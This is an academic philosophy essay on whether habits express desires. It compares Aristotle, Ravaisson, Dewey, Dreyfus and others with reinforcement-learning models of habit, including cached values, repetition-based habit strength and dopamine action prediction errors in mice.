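For Aristotle, the sign of a person's state of character is what they enjoy. Someone who gladly abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate, but someone who abstains and resents it is self-indulgent. Their behavior alone doesn't reveal this difference in what they want. Devaluation tests also distinguish agents that behave alike, but they rely on a change in behavior, whereas Aristotle's test relies on how people feel about what they are already doing.

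Later in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that habit is hard to change because it resembles nature, and he quotes the poet Evenus, who wrote that long practice finally becomes a person's nature. His *Rhetoric* adds that habitual things are pleasant for the same reason. Even effort and concentration, which are normally painful, become pleasant to people who are used to them.

If whatever is habitual becomes pleasant, and people want what is pleasant, then anyone with a habit wants to exercise it. But not every habit is pleasant. The walker who turns toward the old address gets no obvious pleasure from the turn, and many people who bite their nails dislike doing it. Even when a habit is pleasant, the argument shows only that the person wants to do the activity, not that they want anything it brings about.

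In *Aristotle on learning to be good*, Burnyeat (1980) explains how practice might lead people to desire something better than the familiar. Aristotle distinguishes knowing that something is so, which he calls "the that", from understanding why it is so, "the because". A child may at first take it on trust that sharing is just. By sharing, with guidance from adults, the child comes to know this in a fuller sense and makes the judgment their own. Burnyeat thinks Aristotle treats practice as a way of learning such things, much as people learn that a fire is hot by touching it.

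Enjoyment connects the practice to the knowledge. A virtuous person chooses just actions because they are just, and enjoying them properly means enjoying them for the same reason. So in learning to enjoy them, a person learns that they are worth doing for themselves. This takes time, because hearing that something is enjoyable doesn't make anyone enjoy it.

This may not amount to knowledge. People can also learn to enjoy cruelty, so Burnyeat has to rely on the idea of proper enjoyment and on a good upbringing to guide it. But practice can create new desires, even if some are for bad things.

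The new desire can also differ from the person's original motive for practicing. *The Learner's Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle* argues that people can become virtuous even if they don't act from virtuous motives while learning, and that practicing virtuous actions can transform their motives. For example, a child might begin sharing to win praise and come to enjoy sharing itself.

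The cached-value learner at the lever also starts with a reward from outside. But if the child has come to enjoy sharing, the sharing will continue after the praise stops, whereas the learner stops pressing after three presses without a reward. Training raised the cached value of pressing without making pressing itself rewarding, because in the standard algorithm practice doesn't change the rule that assigns rewards.

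A learner more like the child would be easy to design. Suppose that, through repetition, pressing itself became worth 3. After the food lost its worth, the cached value of pressing would fall toward 3 instead of 0. Since grooming is worth only 2, the learner would keep pressing. On a reward-based definition of desire, it would now want to press for its own sake. Unlike the frozen policy, which keeps pressing whatever happens, this learner would soon stop if each press brought a mild shock worth −2, because pressing would then be worth only 1 overall.

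### Desire without choice

Aristotle's virtuous person enjoys acting well, but she must also know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a stable character. He calls choice a deliberative desire for something in one's power. A person who wants some end reasons back from it to something they can do now, and then wants to do that.

Habituation therefore shapes which ends a person cares about, and deliberation finds the means. A generous person may give money to one friend and an afternoon's help to another, so the habit is wanting to help rather than making any particular movement. This resembles the arrangement in which habit selects a goal and planning works out how to reach it.

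The cached-value learner can't meet these conditions, because it doesn't deliberate and has no information about what pressing is for. Although it isn't pressing for the sake of food, it isn't pressing for its own sake either. To do something for its own sake, one has to see some value in doing it, as Owens's truthful speaker values truthfulness. Lacking a further purpose isn't enough, since a person who stumbles has no further purpose in stumbling but doesn't stumble for its own sake.

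The planner doesn't meet all of Aristotle's conditions either, because it presses only to get food, but it can still want the food. The conditions are requirements for acting virtuously, and a person or animal can have desires without meeting them.

Aristotle says that children and other animals act voluntarily but do not choose. They still get angry and have appetite, which is a desire for what is pleasant. So on his view, desires are present in a child who has learned to share gladly but can't explain why sharing is just, and in a dog that has learned to come for food.

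In *On the Soul*, however, Aristotle says that any creature that perceives can feel pleasure and pain, and so has appetite. He adds that appetite requires imagination, roughly the capacity for things to appear to a creature in a certain way. This is a lower standard than premise 1, since a dog that runs toward meat can have an appetite for it without any belief about means and ends, but the meat must appear pleasant to the dog.

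When the cached-value learner chooses to press, nothing about food appears to it, so its pressing doesn't express an appetite for food. It could have an appetite for pressing only if pressing appeared pleasant to it, and that depends on whether a cached value resembles pleasure.

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food that made it ill is a more complicated case, because the rat certainly has appetites. It gets hungry and thirsty, and it avoids eating that food. But an animal with desires can do things that don't express them, so Aristotle's willingness to attribute desires to animals doesn't show that a particular habit of theirs expresses one.

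### Aristotle's habits and the laboratory's

Bernacer and Murillo (2014), in *The Aristotelian conception of habit and its contribution to human neuroscience*, argue that neuroscientists' idea of habit is too narrow. They trace this idea to William James and to associationism, which explains mental life by links between simple units. Barandiaran and Di Paolo's *A genealogical map of the concept of habit* contrasts associationism with a second tradition, organicism, which treats a habit as belonging to a whole organism in its surroundings.

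Bernacer and Murillo point out that the devaluation test makes a goal-directed habit impossible by definition, although tying one's shoelaces seems to be one. They propose dividing habits by whether they increase or reduce a person's control over what they do. For example, a pianist who has drilled passages for years has a "habit-as-learning" if they can break up and recombine the practiced movements to improvise, and a "habit-as-routine" if they can play only what they drilled.

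They also expect the two kinds to feel different. Someone who takes up running finds it painful at first, but may come to enjoy it as it gets easier. In a routine, by contrast, they think pleasure shifts from the outcome to the response itself or to the cue that precedes it, so craving grows while the outcome brings less pleasure. They propose that future experiments test their prediction that a habit-as-learning engages the brain's reward system both before and after the action, whereas a routine mainly engages the system responsible for incentive salience. If the prediction is right, a routine would have a motivating pull of its own, though not necessarily a desire for the outcome.

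Bernacer and Murillo also equate good habits with those that improve control, and bad habits with rigid ones, such as addictions and slips. This doesn't fit Aristotle's account of vice. His self-indulgent person chooses to pursue pleasure, thinks it right to do so, and may be very flexible about how to get it. Flexibility is therefore a sign that a habit involves a desire, whether or not the desire is good.

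Flexible habits don't threaten premise 1, though, because they serve an end the person has in view. A generous woman who regularly gives money to a neighbor will look for another way to help if she learns he is spending it on something that is making him ill. Aristotle gives good reason to think such habits express desires, but they aren't habits by the laboratory test.

### Ravaisson on effort and inclination

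Ravaisson, in *De l'habitude* (1838), focuses more on actions that need less and less thought. He builds on a pattern that the English philosopher Joseph Butler described in 1736: repetition weakens what people passively undergo and strengthens what they actively do. For instance, people who often see others suffer feel less pity, while people who often help become readier to help. Piazza (2025) traces the history of this pattern in *Rethinking the Double Law of Habit with Maine de Biran*.

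Ravaisson argues that both changes create a new tendency. As a sensation fades, it turns into a need. For example, a child lulled to sleep by rocking or a steady noise wakes when it stops. As a movement takes less effort, it turns into an inclination that no longer needs an act of will to start it and often precedes one. He thinks people become good in the same way. In the English translation excerpted in the Lyceum Institute's *Ravaisson on the Formation of Second Nature* (2023), he says that virtue is tiring at first but becomes attractive with practice, "as a desire that forgets itself or that is unaware of itself".

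The sleeping child is weak evidence for a need. People wake at many sudden changes, so a child who wakes when a noise stops may only have adjusted to it. It would be more convincing if the child tried to restart the rocking.

Paul Ricœur, another French philosopher, objected in 1950 that habit never creates needs. As Piazza explains, Ricœur thought habit only gives an existing need a customary form, which is the easiest to satisfy. On this view, a habit can serve a desire but can't create it. For example, a person who relies on a sleeping pill already needed rest, and habit has settled how they get it.

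Ricœur's objection is hard to test, because one can almost always find an older need behind a new one. It is also compatible with new desires. If the person insists on the pill and refuses a drink that would work just as well, they want something they didn't want before, even if the need for rest gave rise to that desire. The new desire need not bring more enjoyment. Maine de Biran, whom Ravaisson drew on, observed in 1802 that habit can make the same food both blander and more necessary.

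Ravaisson's main argument is that existing theories can't explain inclination. A physical change in the organs might make a movement easier, but he thinks it couldn't make anyone inclined to perform it. Better understanding and more precise control of the movement are not enough to explain the inclination either, because will and consciousness recede as the movement improves, which should not happen if that explanation were right.

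The first part of this argument fails if an inclination is just a tendency to act, because the cached-value learner acquires a tendency to press through a purely mechanical change in a stored number.

Ravaisson could reply that he means an inclination people can feel. Sinclair (2011), in *Ravaisson and the force of habit*, interprets him as answering David Hume and Thomas Reid, who doubted that anyone could know habit as a force. On this reading, Ravaisson holds that people experience the force itself, as a tendency or inclination, and not only its effects. That is plausible for someone who feels restless after missing a daily run. But if the feeling is the evidence for a desire, habits without the feeling lack that evidence, and most slips seem to be of that kind.

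Ravaisson's view also leaves unclear where desire ends. Gaitán and Castresana (2014), in *On habit and the mind-body problem. The view of Felix Ravaisson*, emphasize that habits come in degrees. A new driver still relies heavily on thought, while a rally driver's habits are almost instinctive. Ravaisson puts tics at the far end, saying that they begin as more or less voluntary movements and become convulsive. If every inclination that develops out of voluntary action is a desire, a person with such a tic wants to twitch even while trying not to. Gaitán and Castresana say that for Ravaisson consciousness never disappears completely, which might help define the limit of desire. But Ravaisson writes that the inclination often escapes will and consciousness entirely.

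### Dewey on habits as demands

Dewey attributes a pull of this kind to every habit. He suggests thinking about gambling and drinking, which plainly drive people to act, even against their resolutions. The pull is harder to notice in skills such as walking or typing, which people tend to think of as tools that lie idle until someone decides to use them. Dewey concludes that all habits are demands for certain kinds of activity, and that together they form a person's effective desires, the desires that produce action.

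Dewey's example of an ineffective wish is a man with bad posture who tells himself to stand up straight. The man only stands badly in a different way, because he has no habit that could carry out the wish. In Chapter IV of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he similarly describes a habit as an ability to use natural conditions as means to ends.

For Dewey, a habit is an acquired sensitivity to certain kinds of situation, and it doesn't have to involve repeated behavior. A man with a habit of giving way to anger might show it in a single murderous attack. The cached-value learner's habit is much narrower, since it consists of one response to one lever.

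It is doubtful that what is true of drinking is true of all habits. A good typist can spend a week without a keyboard and feel no urge to type. Dewey would answer that a habit is at work even when nobody can see it, as when someone who can walk judges distances differently while sitting still. This example shows that the ability to walk affects how a person sees things, but not that the person feels any demand to walk.

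Dewey's account of how people come to have conscious aims is more helpful. He says a habit moves toward some result whether or not the person has that result in mind, and that people form an idea of the result when something blocks the habit. Someone who makes coffee every morning without thinking may notice only when the machine breaks that they want coffee, and then go out to buy some. By contrast, neither the professor at the barrier nor the cached-value learner with a box in front of its lever looks for another way to get the result the habit would have produced.

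So blocking a habit can help show whether a desire is behind it. The test isn't conclusive, because the obstacle might create the desire instead of revealing it. If, before the machine broke, the coffee drinker would have skipped the coffee on learning it was stale, that would be evidence that the desire was already there.

Some of Dewey's followers think habits should be examined together rather than one at a time. Bermúdez and Felletti describe Miyahara and Robertson's version of Dewey's view, in which purposes belong to networks of habits in suitable surroundings. A driver gets home through many habits that work together with lanes and road signs, without having to represent a goal or follow explicit rules. A habit with few connections to others tends to produce rigid repetition, and Miyahara and Robertson don't count it as intelligent.

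By this standard, the learner's single habit of pressing is unintelligent. When the learner also has to fetch the food from a tray, its two habits affect each other, but if the food becomes worse, the effect spreads slowly from one habit to the other.

A larger network might adapt better, but Bermúdez and Felletti doubt that links between habits and surroundings are enough to show how an action makes sense from the agent's own point of view. They think this may require reference to the agent's goals or reasons. Adding more cached values would not give a learner a record of what its actions were for.

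## Skilled action without a represented goal

The mid-twentieth-century French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who built on his work, denied that people need to represent the goals of their actions. Their main evidence is skilled coping, fluent and practiced action that responds to a situation without deliberation, such as returning a tennis serve or steering through a bend. If a tennis player can want to return the serve without representing that goal, a habit might express a desire without representing an outcome.

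### Schneider and motor intentionality

Merleau-Ponty discussed Schneider, a German soldier who suffered serious brain injuries in the First World War. As Bermúdez and Felletti describe the case, Schneider could still perform habitual actions, such as grabbing his nose, but had great difficulty with "abstract" movements that have no use in the situation, such as pointing to his nose on request. Merleau-Ponty inferred that there are two independent kinds of intentionality, or directedness at something. Motor intentionality directs the body toward things in routine action, while cognitive intentionality is reflective control that depends on representations.

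Schneider's case shows that someone can lose much of one ability and keep the other. It doesn't show that people perform routine actions without representing an outcome, because his difficulty was with movements that had no practical outcome to represent. It would be more informative to know whether he stopped a routine action as soon as its result became worthless to him.

The two kinds of control also work closely together in healthy people. Bermúdez and Felletti point out that people sign their names more slowly when the signature matters, and use their driving habits to reach a restaurant they have never visited. If motor intentionality involves no representations, it is hard to explain how a represented goal can direct it.

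### How a situation draws an expert to act

*Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes five stages of learning a skill. A novice driver follows rules such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver leaving the freeway weighs the speed and the road surface, decides what to do, and feels relieved or shaken afterward. A proficient driver senses at once that the car is going too fast but still has to decide how to slow down, whereas an expert slows down without comparing alternatives.

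Dreyfus thinks emotional involvement drives the later stages of skill acquisition, because good and bad experiences strengthen the responses that worked and inhibit those that didn't. Through this process, which is close to model-free learning, experts come to distinguish a very large number of situations, each paired with a response.

Dreyfus's main example is a tennis swing. A beginner tries to watch the ball and keep the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert absorbed in a game feels their arm go to the right position, as though the ball, the court and the running opponent were drawing it there. When something is slightly off, the player feels a tension, and moving the right way relieves it. The player can sense whether a movement brings them closer to the best position, but can't say what that position is. Merleau-Ponty described this as a tendency to get a "maximal grip" on a situation,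 and compared it to the way gallery visitors drift to the distance from which they can see a picture best.

Dreyfus uses the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman to explain how someone could approach a goal this way without representing it. Freeman thought that an animal's successes and failures shape the connections in its brain into something like a landscape of hills and valleys. A familiar kind of situation puts the brain's activity somewhere on that landscape, and the animal makes movements that take the activity downhill. The slope at each point guides the animal, much as the caller in the children's game guides a player by saying "hot" or "cold". The caller has to know where the object is, but nothing in the animal's brain represents the bottom of the valley.

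Cached values can guide an agent in much the same way. They rank the available actions in each situation, so an agent that always takes the highest-ranked one may travel a long way to a reward without representing it. They also share a weakness with Freeman's landscape. If experience shapes the landscape's valleys, making the reward worthless won't reshape them until the animal has new experience.

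Dreyfus compares experts with neural networks, but only up to a point. He uses simple networks to show how past experience can change a response without leaving any memory of particular events, since training alters only the strengths of connections. These networks learn from a trainer who supplies the right output for each input. He mentions reinforcement learning only as work under way, and objects that the researcher decides what counts as success, whereas for an agent in the world success depends on satisfaction. He adds that a network without a body has no emotional response to its successes and failures. So although skill as he describes it resembles a trained policy, he gives no support to the idea that such a policy wants anything.

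The objection about who defines success isn't decisive, because rats don't choose what satisfies them either, and people still think rats want food. The missing emotional response matters more, at least to someone who thinks a desire must involve feeling.

### From coping to wanting

Dreyfus doesn't present his account as a theory of desire, but a defender of habits could use it to argue as follows:

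1. An expert's action is purposive, so it expresses something the expert wants.
2. The expert doesn't represent the goal of the action.
3. Therefore, an agent can want something without representing it.

If this argument is sound, an action can express a desire for an outcome that plays no part in the agent's thinking, and the first premise of the argument that only planners want things is false.

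The evidence for the second step comes mostly from what acting feels like. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, list activities that Dreyfus thought people perform without constantly representing their aim, including playing tennis, driving to the office, brushing one's teeth, rolling over in bed, and drumming one's fingers during a dull lecture. Dreyfus also liked to cite the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and realized it only a moment later.

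Such reports show that an expert can be unaware of a goal while acting, but an unconscious representation of the goal might still guide the action. Dreyfus replies that the best position of the racket is too subtle for the player to represent. That is plausible for the racket's exact angle, but the player may still represent the simpler goal of getting the ball back over the net and rely on practice for the details of the swing.

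Dreyfus's description of the five stages supports this reading. He says that the proficient performer sees what needs to be achieved, and that the expert also sees how to achieve it. He would deny that seeing a goal in the situation means mentally representing it. But Webber (2002), in *Doing without representation*, argues that Dreyfus's evidence shows only that an action doesn't need a *conceptual* representation of its goal. A representation can have another form, as a picture does. The planner at the lever likewise needs only a nonconceptual entry for food with a value attached to it.

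John McDowell and Dreyfus debated the role of concepts in skilled action in the 2000s, an exchange Zahavi (2012) reviews in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*. McDowell holds that concepts are already at work in what adults perceive and do, not only in the judgments they make afterward. Dreyfus called this view the "Myth of the Mental". He argued that people share their coping skills with infants and higher animals, and that stepping back to reflect disrupts those skills. McDowell replied that Dreyfus was treating the mind as detached from bodily life. Zahavi points out that both connect the mind with concepts and reasons but disagree about whether it is present in absorbed action.

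If McDowell is right, skilled adults are not examples of purposive action without concepts. But his view would be hard to reconcile with the idea that planning distinguishes genuine desire from habit. He says people acquire the capacity to act intentionally when they learn a language, which rats don't have even if they can plan.

McDowell's view also makes it risky to draw conclusions about simpler agents from human experts. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward criticizes the idea that human reason is a separate layer on top of people's skills for dealing with their surroundings. If reason changes those skills, the fluent responses of a tennis player and a cached-value learner could have very different explanations.

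A further problem, which Zahavi raises, is that Dreyfus is inconsistent about whether absorbed action involves any experience. In some places he describes a felt pull. In others he compares the expert to a pilot following a radio beacon that gives a signal only when the plane strays off course, and says that a pilot on course has no experience of it at all. He also likens Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers. If the felt tension is the evidence that experts want something, this evidence disappears when they perform perfectly, even though they still want to win.

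### What experts think about

Other critics argue that experts think more than Dreyfus allows. Dreyfus holds that strong chess players can make a move every five to ten seconds without playing much worse, and that at this speed they must rely almost entirely on intuition. He accepts that players also analyze positions, but thinks their analysis rests on intuitions that involve no reasoning. Montero (2011), in *Intuitions without concepts lose the game*, argues that even these intuitions are entirely rational. Fast play alone can't settle the matter, because very different processes can produce quick, good moves. A player with little time to compare alternatives can still see the point of a move in an instant, and neural networks can choose strong moves without searching ahead.

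The evidence from sport is also mixed. Players sometimes "choke" when they start to monitor movements that they normally make automatically, which suggests that thinking interferes with skilled action. Toner, Montero and Moran (2015), in *The perils of automaticity*, argue that relying on automatic processes is also risky, and that skilled performers need conscious processing to avoid errors and meet the changing demands of competition. Bermúdez, in *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, examines choking and experts' poor memory of their own performances, and concludes that skilled action requires deliberate control of attention. Players can control their attention without monitoring their movements, so both sides may be right about different parts of a performance.

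Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain proposed a division of labor of this kind in 2016. Pacherie and Mylopoulos (2021) explain in *Beyond automaticity* that, on the 2016 account, practice makes movements more automatic, which frees the expert to attend to the situation as a whole. When a familiar situation is still difficult, as when a player returns an opponent's volley, cognitive control continues to influence how the player moves. This control includes directing attention, holding information in mind, and switching between goals, and it doesn't have to be conscious reasoning.

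Pacherie and Mylopoulos distinguish three ways skilled action is flexible. A player such as Rafael Nadal adjusts to the speed and spin of each ball. He also responds to the state of play, such as where his opponent is standing. Finally, his shots depend on what he is trying to do. If he intends to play aggressively from the back of the court, he is more likely to choose a deep backhand than a drop shot when either would work. If his opponent turns out to be strong from the back, Nadal can change his plan and start drawing him to the net.

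This third kind of flexibility matters most for desire, because it allows something like a devaluation test for experts. Suppose a coach stops a practice match and says only points won at the net will count from now on. A good player will start playing differently on the next point, without first hitting a series of deep backhands that earn nothing. The swing may be as automatic as before, but which swing the player makes depends on what is currently worth achieving. The player must therefore represent the goal somewhere, even if they don't experience it during the swing.

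Feints suggest that such control can reach into the middle of a stroke. A player can prepare an attacking forehand and turn it into a drop shot at the last moment. Pacherie and Mylopoulos argue that this would be impossible if the stroke were a simple chain of movements, each setting off the next. They think experts store actions as a hierarchy of parts, so a player can replace the last part and keep the rest. A study of ballet dancers by Bläsing and colleagues offers some support. The dancers judged which of the nine component movements of a jump, the *pas assemblé*, belonged together. The experts' judgments formed a clear hierarchy that matched the phases of the jump, while the novices' judgments showed almost no hierarchy. But these were judgments about the movements, so they are weaker evidence about what controls the jump during a performance.

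Dreyfus's argument therefore works better for the details of skilled movement than for its goals. The player doesn't represent the best angle of the racket, but they probably don't want that angle either, except as part of a good shot.

### Impulsive habits and spontaneous skills

Dreyfus and Merleau-Ponty tend to treat habit and skill together. If the two differ, evidence that skilled actions express desires may not extend to habits. Ryle's contrast between mindless habits and intelligent skills is too sharp, but there are more careful ways to distinguish them.

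Douskos (2018), in *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts*, gives the example of John, who always takes the same route home from work out of habit, but uses different lanes and changes gear at different points each day. The same drive can therefore be habitual in one respect and skilled in another.

In another paper, which Bermúdez and Felletti summarize, Douskos argues that habit and skill are automatic in different senses. Habits are impulsive, meaning that a familiar situation tends to produce a particular response. The response need not be hasty, since someone may have a habit of slowly looking up at the ceiling on entering a church. Skills are spontaneous, meaning that the person can respond to a range of situations in ways that serve their goals. Skill requires attention to find the right response, whereas people who act impulsively pay little attention to whether their actions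 fit their current goals, which is why habits lead to slips.

The distinction makes sense of the driver who misses the turn toward her friend's house. She goes the wrong way impulsively, but she steers around a cyclist and brakes for a red light as skillfully as ever. Her steering shows that she wants to avoid a crash, but not that she wants to go where the car is heading.

Douskos argues that a habit can explain an act that follows deliberation as well as an impulsive one, so automaticity isn't essential to habit. Someone who habitually takes the bus may think about the alternatives and still take it partly out of habit. A habit like this could easily carry out a present desire, so Douskos's distinction counts only against treating impulsive habits as expressions of desire.

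Some researchers reject a firm division between habit and skill. Cappuccio (2023), in *Dreyfus is right*, argues that control based on habitual dispositions is the true hallmark of skill. In a paper on sport, Cappuccio and several colleagues argue that the habits involved in athletes' movements are themselves intelligent and flexible. Du, Krakauer and Haith (2022), in *The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans*, suggest that the habits behind slips are the kind most likely to be related to motor skill. They think some of the intermediate steps in a skilled action become habitual, which makes the action faster but less flexible. If so, habits are parts of skills, though a part need not be as flexible as the whole skill.

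### Choosing when to plan

Pacherie and Mylopoulos connect skill directly with cached values. In their example, Pierre, a lifelong Parisian, uses a model-free method to choose his route to work: he takes bus 27 because experience has taught him that it is fastest. For an unfamiliar trip, from the dentist to the opera ticket office, he uses a model-based method, consulting his knowledge of the transport network. Bus 52 would get stuck in traffic, and metro line 9 would leave him with a ten-minute walk in the rain, so he takes two other metro lines.

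Pacherie and Mylopoulos argue that experts have detailed models of their field and are good at judging when to use them. Nadal, for example, can reuse a strategy that has always beaten a certain opponent, but think carefully before facing a rising star for the first time. They call this ability metacontrol, and suggest that it works by weighing the likely benefit of planning against the time and effort it takes. Bermúdez and Felletti add that a habit, by contrast, offers only the model-free solution.

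There is some evidence that people weigh costs and benefits in this way. In 2017 Kool and colleagues varied how much participants could win on each round of a task, and found that they planned more when the stakes were high. Participants didn't do this in a second task that lacked the trade-off between cost and reward, so they weren't simply following a rule to plan whenever there was more to win. This evidence concerns people in general, not experts in particular. Pacherie and Mylopoulos predict that experts' long training makes them better than others at choosing when to plan, but they cite no direct test of this.

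Pierre's bus ride also shows that experts and people with habits don't differ simply in whether they have a choice. Pierre takes bus 27 out of habit, but he also has a model of the network that he could use at any time. If he heard that bus 27 wasn't running, he would work out another route before leaving home. His habit serves his desire to get to work because he can override it when it no longer does. When he is distracted and boards bus 27 on his way to the dentist, he has the same model but fails to use it. Whether a habitual action carries out a present desire may therefore depend on what the rest of the person's mind is doing at the time, not only on how the habit works.

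### Whether a pull to act is a desire

Suppose an agent feels drawn to move but has no goal represented anywhere in its mind. Dreyfus gives two conditions for the movement to be the agent's own action. The agent must be able to stop at will, and the situation must draw the movement out of the agent. The second condition is meant to exclude movements caused by an electrode in the brain.

A habitual nail-biter meets both conditions. She can stop when she notices, and a tense meeting prompts her to bite. She may feel a tension that biting relieves, but still dislike the habit and get nothing from it that she values. Feeling drawn to bite resembles what Carruthers calls an urge, and incentive salience can produce a similar pull without pleasure. If an urge is enough for desire, she wants to bite her nails, but it doesn't follow that she wants any result of biting them.

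Dreyfus's comparisons also show why orderly movement toward an end state isn't enough for desire. He likens skilled action to a soap film that becomes a sphere because each part of it responds to local forces, and to a river that flows down a hill. Neither the film nor the river represents where it will end up or wants to get there. For the argument from coping to wanting to succeed, the tennis player must differ from them in some way other than representing a goal.

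Dreyfus mentions a difference but gives it little weight. He agrees with the philosopher John Searle that an action succeeds only if it brings the world into line with "what we would want if we thought about it". A tennis player who thought about it would want to win the point, so a good return succeeds. The walker who turns toward the old address would want to go to the new one, so the turn fails. This standard works for people, but only because they have other desires, which they can discover by thinking. It doesn't show that an agent that represented no goals could want anything.

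The cached-value learner can't meet this standard, since there is nothing it would want if it thought about it. An observer therefore can't easily say when it has made a mistake. Dreyfus notices a similar problem with neural networks. When a trained network responds to a new case in an unexpected way, a researcher can say that it failed to generalize, or that it had been grouping cases by a different similarity. Likewise, if the cached-value learner is trained on a brown lever and then presses a brown door handle, it may have mistaken the handle for a lever, or it may have learned to press brown things. When a tennis player hits the ball out, an observer can tell it was a mistake because she corrects her next shot to land it in.

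In some ways, the learner seems more like the expert than the nail-biter. Experience improved its choices, and it stops after three useless presses, whereas people bite their nails for decades. With a large neural network in place of its two stored numbers, it could also adjust to small differences in its surroundings, as Nadal adjusts to the spin of each ball. But the learner still presses when the food becomes worthless. If its values still depended only on past reward, a better network would make the pressing more skillful but wouldn't stop it. The frozen policy is closer to the nail-biter because it continues however little reward it gets, but it can't even notice and stop, as she can.

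The learner most closely resembles one part of the expert, her practiced stroke in response to a certain kind of ball. In a match, that stroke serves her desire to win, and she will use a different one when it no longer does. The learner has a practiced response but no such desire guiding its use.

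## Whether habits store values at all

The case for calling a habit a desire in its own right depends heavily on the cached value, which on Haas's theory amounts to a desire to press. But a real habit, unlike the cached-value learner, might store only how often someone has performed an action in a situation, and not how well it went. If so, one could accept that cached values are desires and still deny that habits are.

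### A habit made only of repetition

The idea that repetition matters in itself is old. Edward Thorndike, who thought that reward strengthens habits, also proposed a "law of exercise", the idea that merely performing an action makes an animal more likely to repeat it. Kevin Miller and colleagues point out that ideas like this conflict with the standard view that equates habits with model-free learning. In 2019 Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig built a model of habits that form without reward. They tested it in computer simulations rather than on living creatures, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019).

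In the model, a goal-directed system chooses actions for their outcomes, while a habit system keeps track of what the agent does. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same rule for the habit system:

H ← H + α(A − H).

Here H is the strength of the habit of taking a given action in a given situation, α is the learning rate, and A is the greatest strength the habit can reach. The rule has no term for reward. H rises quickly at first and then levels off, as people's own ratings of a new habit tend to do. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* applies a similar rule to a choice between two actions. Both strengths start at 0.5, and each choice moves the chosen action's strength toward 1 and the other's toward 0.

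Suppose a repetition learner follows this two-action rule at the lever, with the same 0.5 learning rate as the cached-value learner. Its habit system starts with no preference, so something else, such as planning, has to produce the first presses.

| Press | Reward | Cached value of pressing | Habit strength of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.75 | 0.938 |
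| 4 | 10 | 9.375 | 0.969 |
| *Food becomes worthless* | | 9.375 | 0.969 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.69 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.34 | 0.992 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.996 |

Both learners go back to the lever after devaluation, so a devaluation test can't distinguish them, but their behavior differs with further experience. The cached-value learner gives up after three useless presses, while the repetition learner's habit gets stronger with each press, and would do so even if pressing brought a shock.

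The habit weakens only if something makes the learner take a different action. At this learning rate, grooming once is enough to make grooming the stronger habit. With a rate of 0.1 and a long history of pressing, the learner would have to groom seven times. This suggests that if habits store repetition, a person has to practice a different action to break one, whereas if they store values, learning that the outcome is no longer good should be enough.

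On most theories by which the cached-value learner has a desire, the repetition learner lacks it. A habit strength of 0.969 is neither a reward nor an expected value, so on Haas's theory the learner doesn't want to press. On Dretske's theory it doesn't want food even while the food is good, because food doesn't strengthen its pressing. On the simplest dispositional theory it still wants to press and wants food, and Spurrett could still say that it prefers pressing, since its habit strengths rank the two actions. But both conclusions also apply to the frozen policy.

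### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

If the brain learns habits by repetition, it needs a signal other than the reward prediction error. The rule suggests the term A − H, which is large when the agent does something it has rarely done in that situation and close to zero when it does the usual thing. Neuroscientists call this an action prediction error. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for it in mice in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*.

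Thirsty mice heard a burst of overlapping tones and went left or right for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when a reward arrived and dipped when it didn't. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse turned toward the side opposite the recording site, and reward made little difference.

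The signal in the tail behaved as an action prediction error should. It shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected had no detectable effect on it.

The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice chose. The stimulation didn't change the choice a mouse was making at the time, but over a session the mice became more likely to make the choice it had accompanied. In a separate test, they neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation. This suggests that the signal can strengthen an action without being rewarding.

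But repetition can't teach a task by itself. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a system that learned only from action prediction errors kept repeating its initial random choices. A system that learned from reward mastered the task, and the two together learned it faster. As training went on, the repetition system came to control the choices. The mice showed a similar pattern. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it disrupted the mice's choices more and more once they were choosing correctly over about 65 percent of the time.

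In the simulations, the trained animal still estimates how much reward to expect after each sound, but this estimate no longer drives its choice. Someone who identifies desire with expected value could therefore say the animal has a desire, but its habit wouldn't express it. The experiments support this account of how habits form, but it is the models that predict such habits survive devaluation.

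Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that these associations can be thought of as storing the actions' long-term value, because the mice first repeated the actions in pursuit of reward. This would blur the distinction between value and repetition. But an association can be a sign of value without being an estimate of it. The most stained page in a cookbook probably has a good recipe, because cooks return to recipes they like, but a cook who had to make a dish they hated every day would stain that page just as much.

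### Learning from mistakes, or repeating them

People's mistakes can help distinguish stored values from stored repetition. Suppose someone is learning which of three keys goes with a picture of a cat. The middle key is correct, but they have pressed the left-hand key three times and the right-hand key once. If they store values, the left-hand key should now have the lowest value, so their next mistake is more likely to be the right-hand key. If they store repetition, each press of the left-hand key has strengthened that habit, so they are likely to press it again.

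Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, examined such mistakes in seven datasets from 594 people. Participants learned which key to press for each of two to six pictures at a time. With few pictures, they could rely on working memory, which holds a small amount of information for a short time, and they tended to avoid their earlier mistakes. This tendency disappeared with six pictures in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. In two datasets, the mistakes people made late in learning large sets were ones they had already made more often than the alternative mistake.

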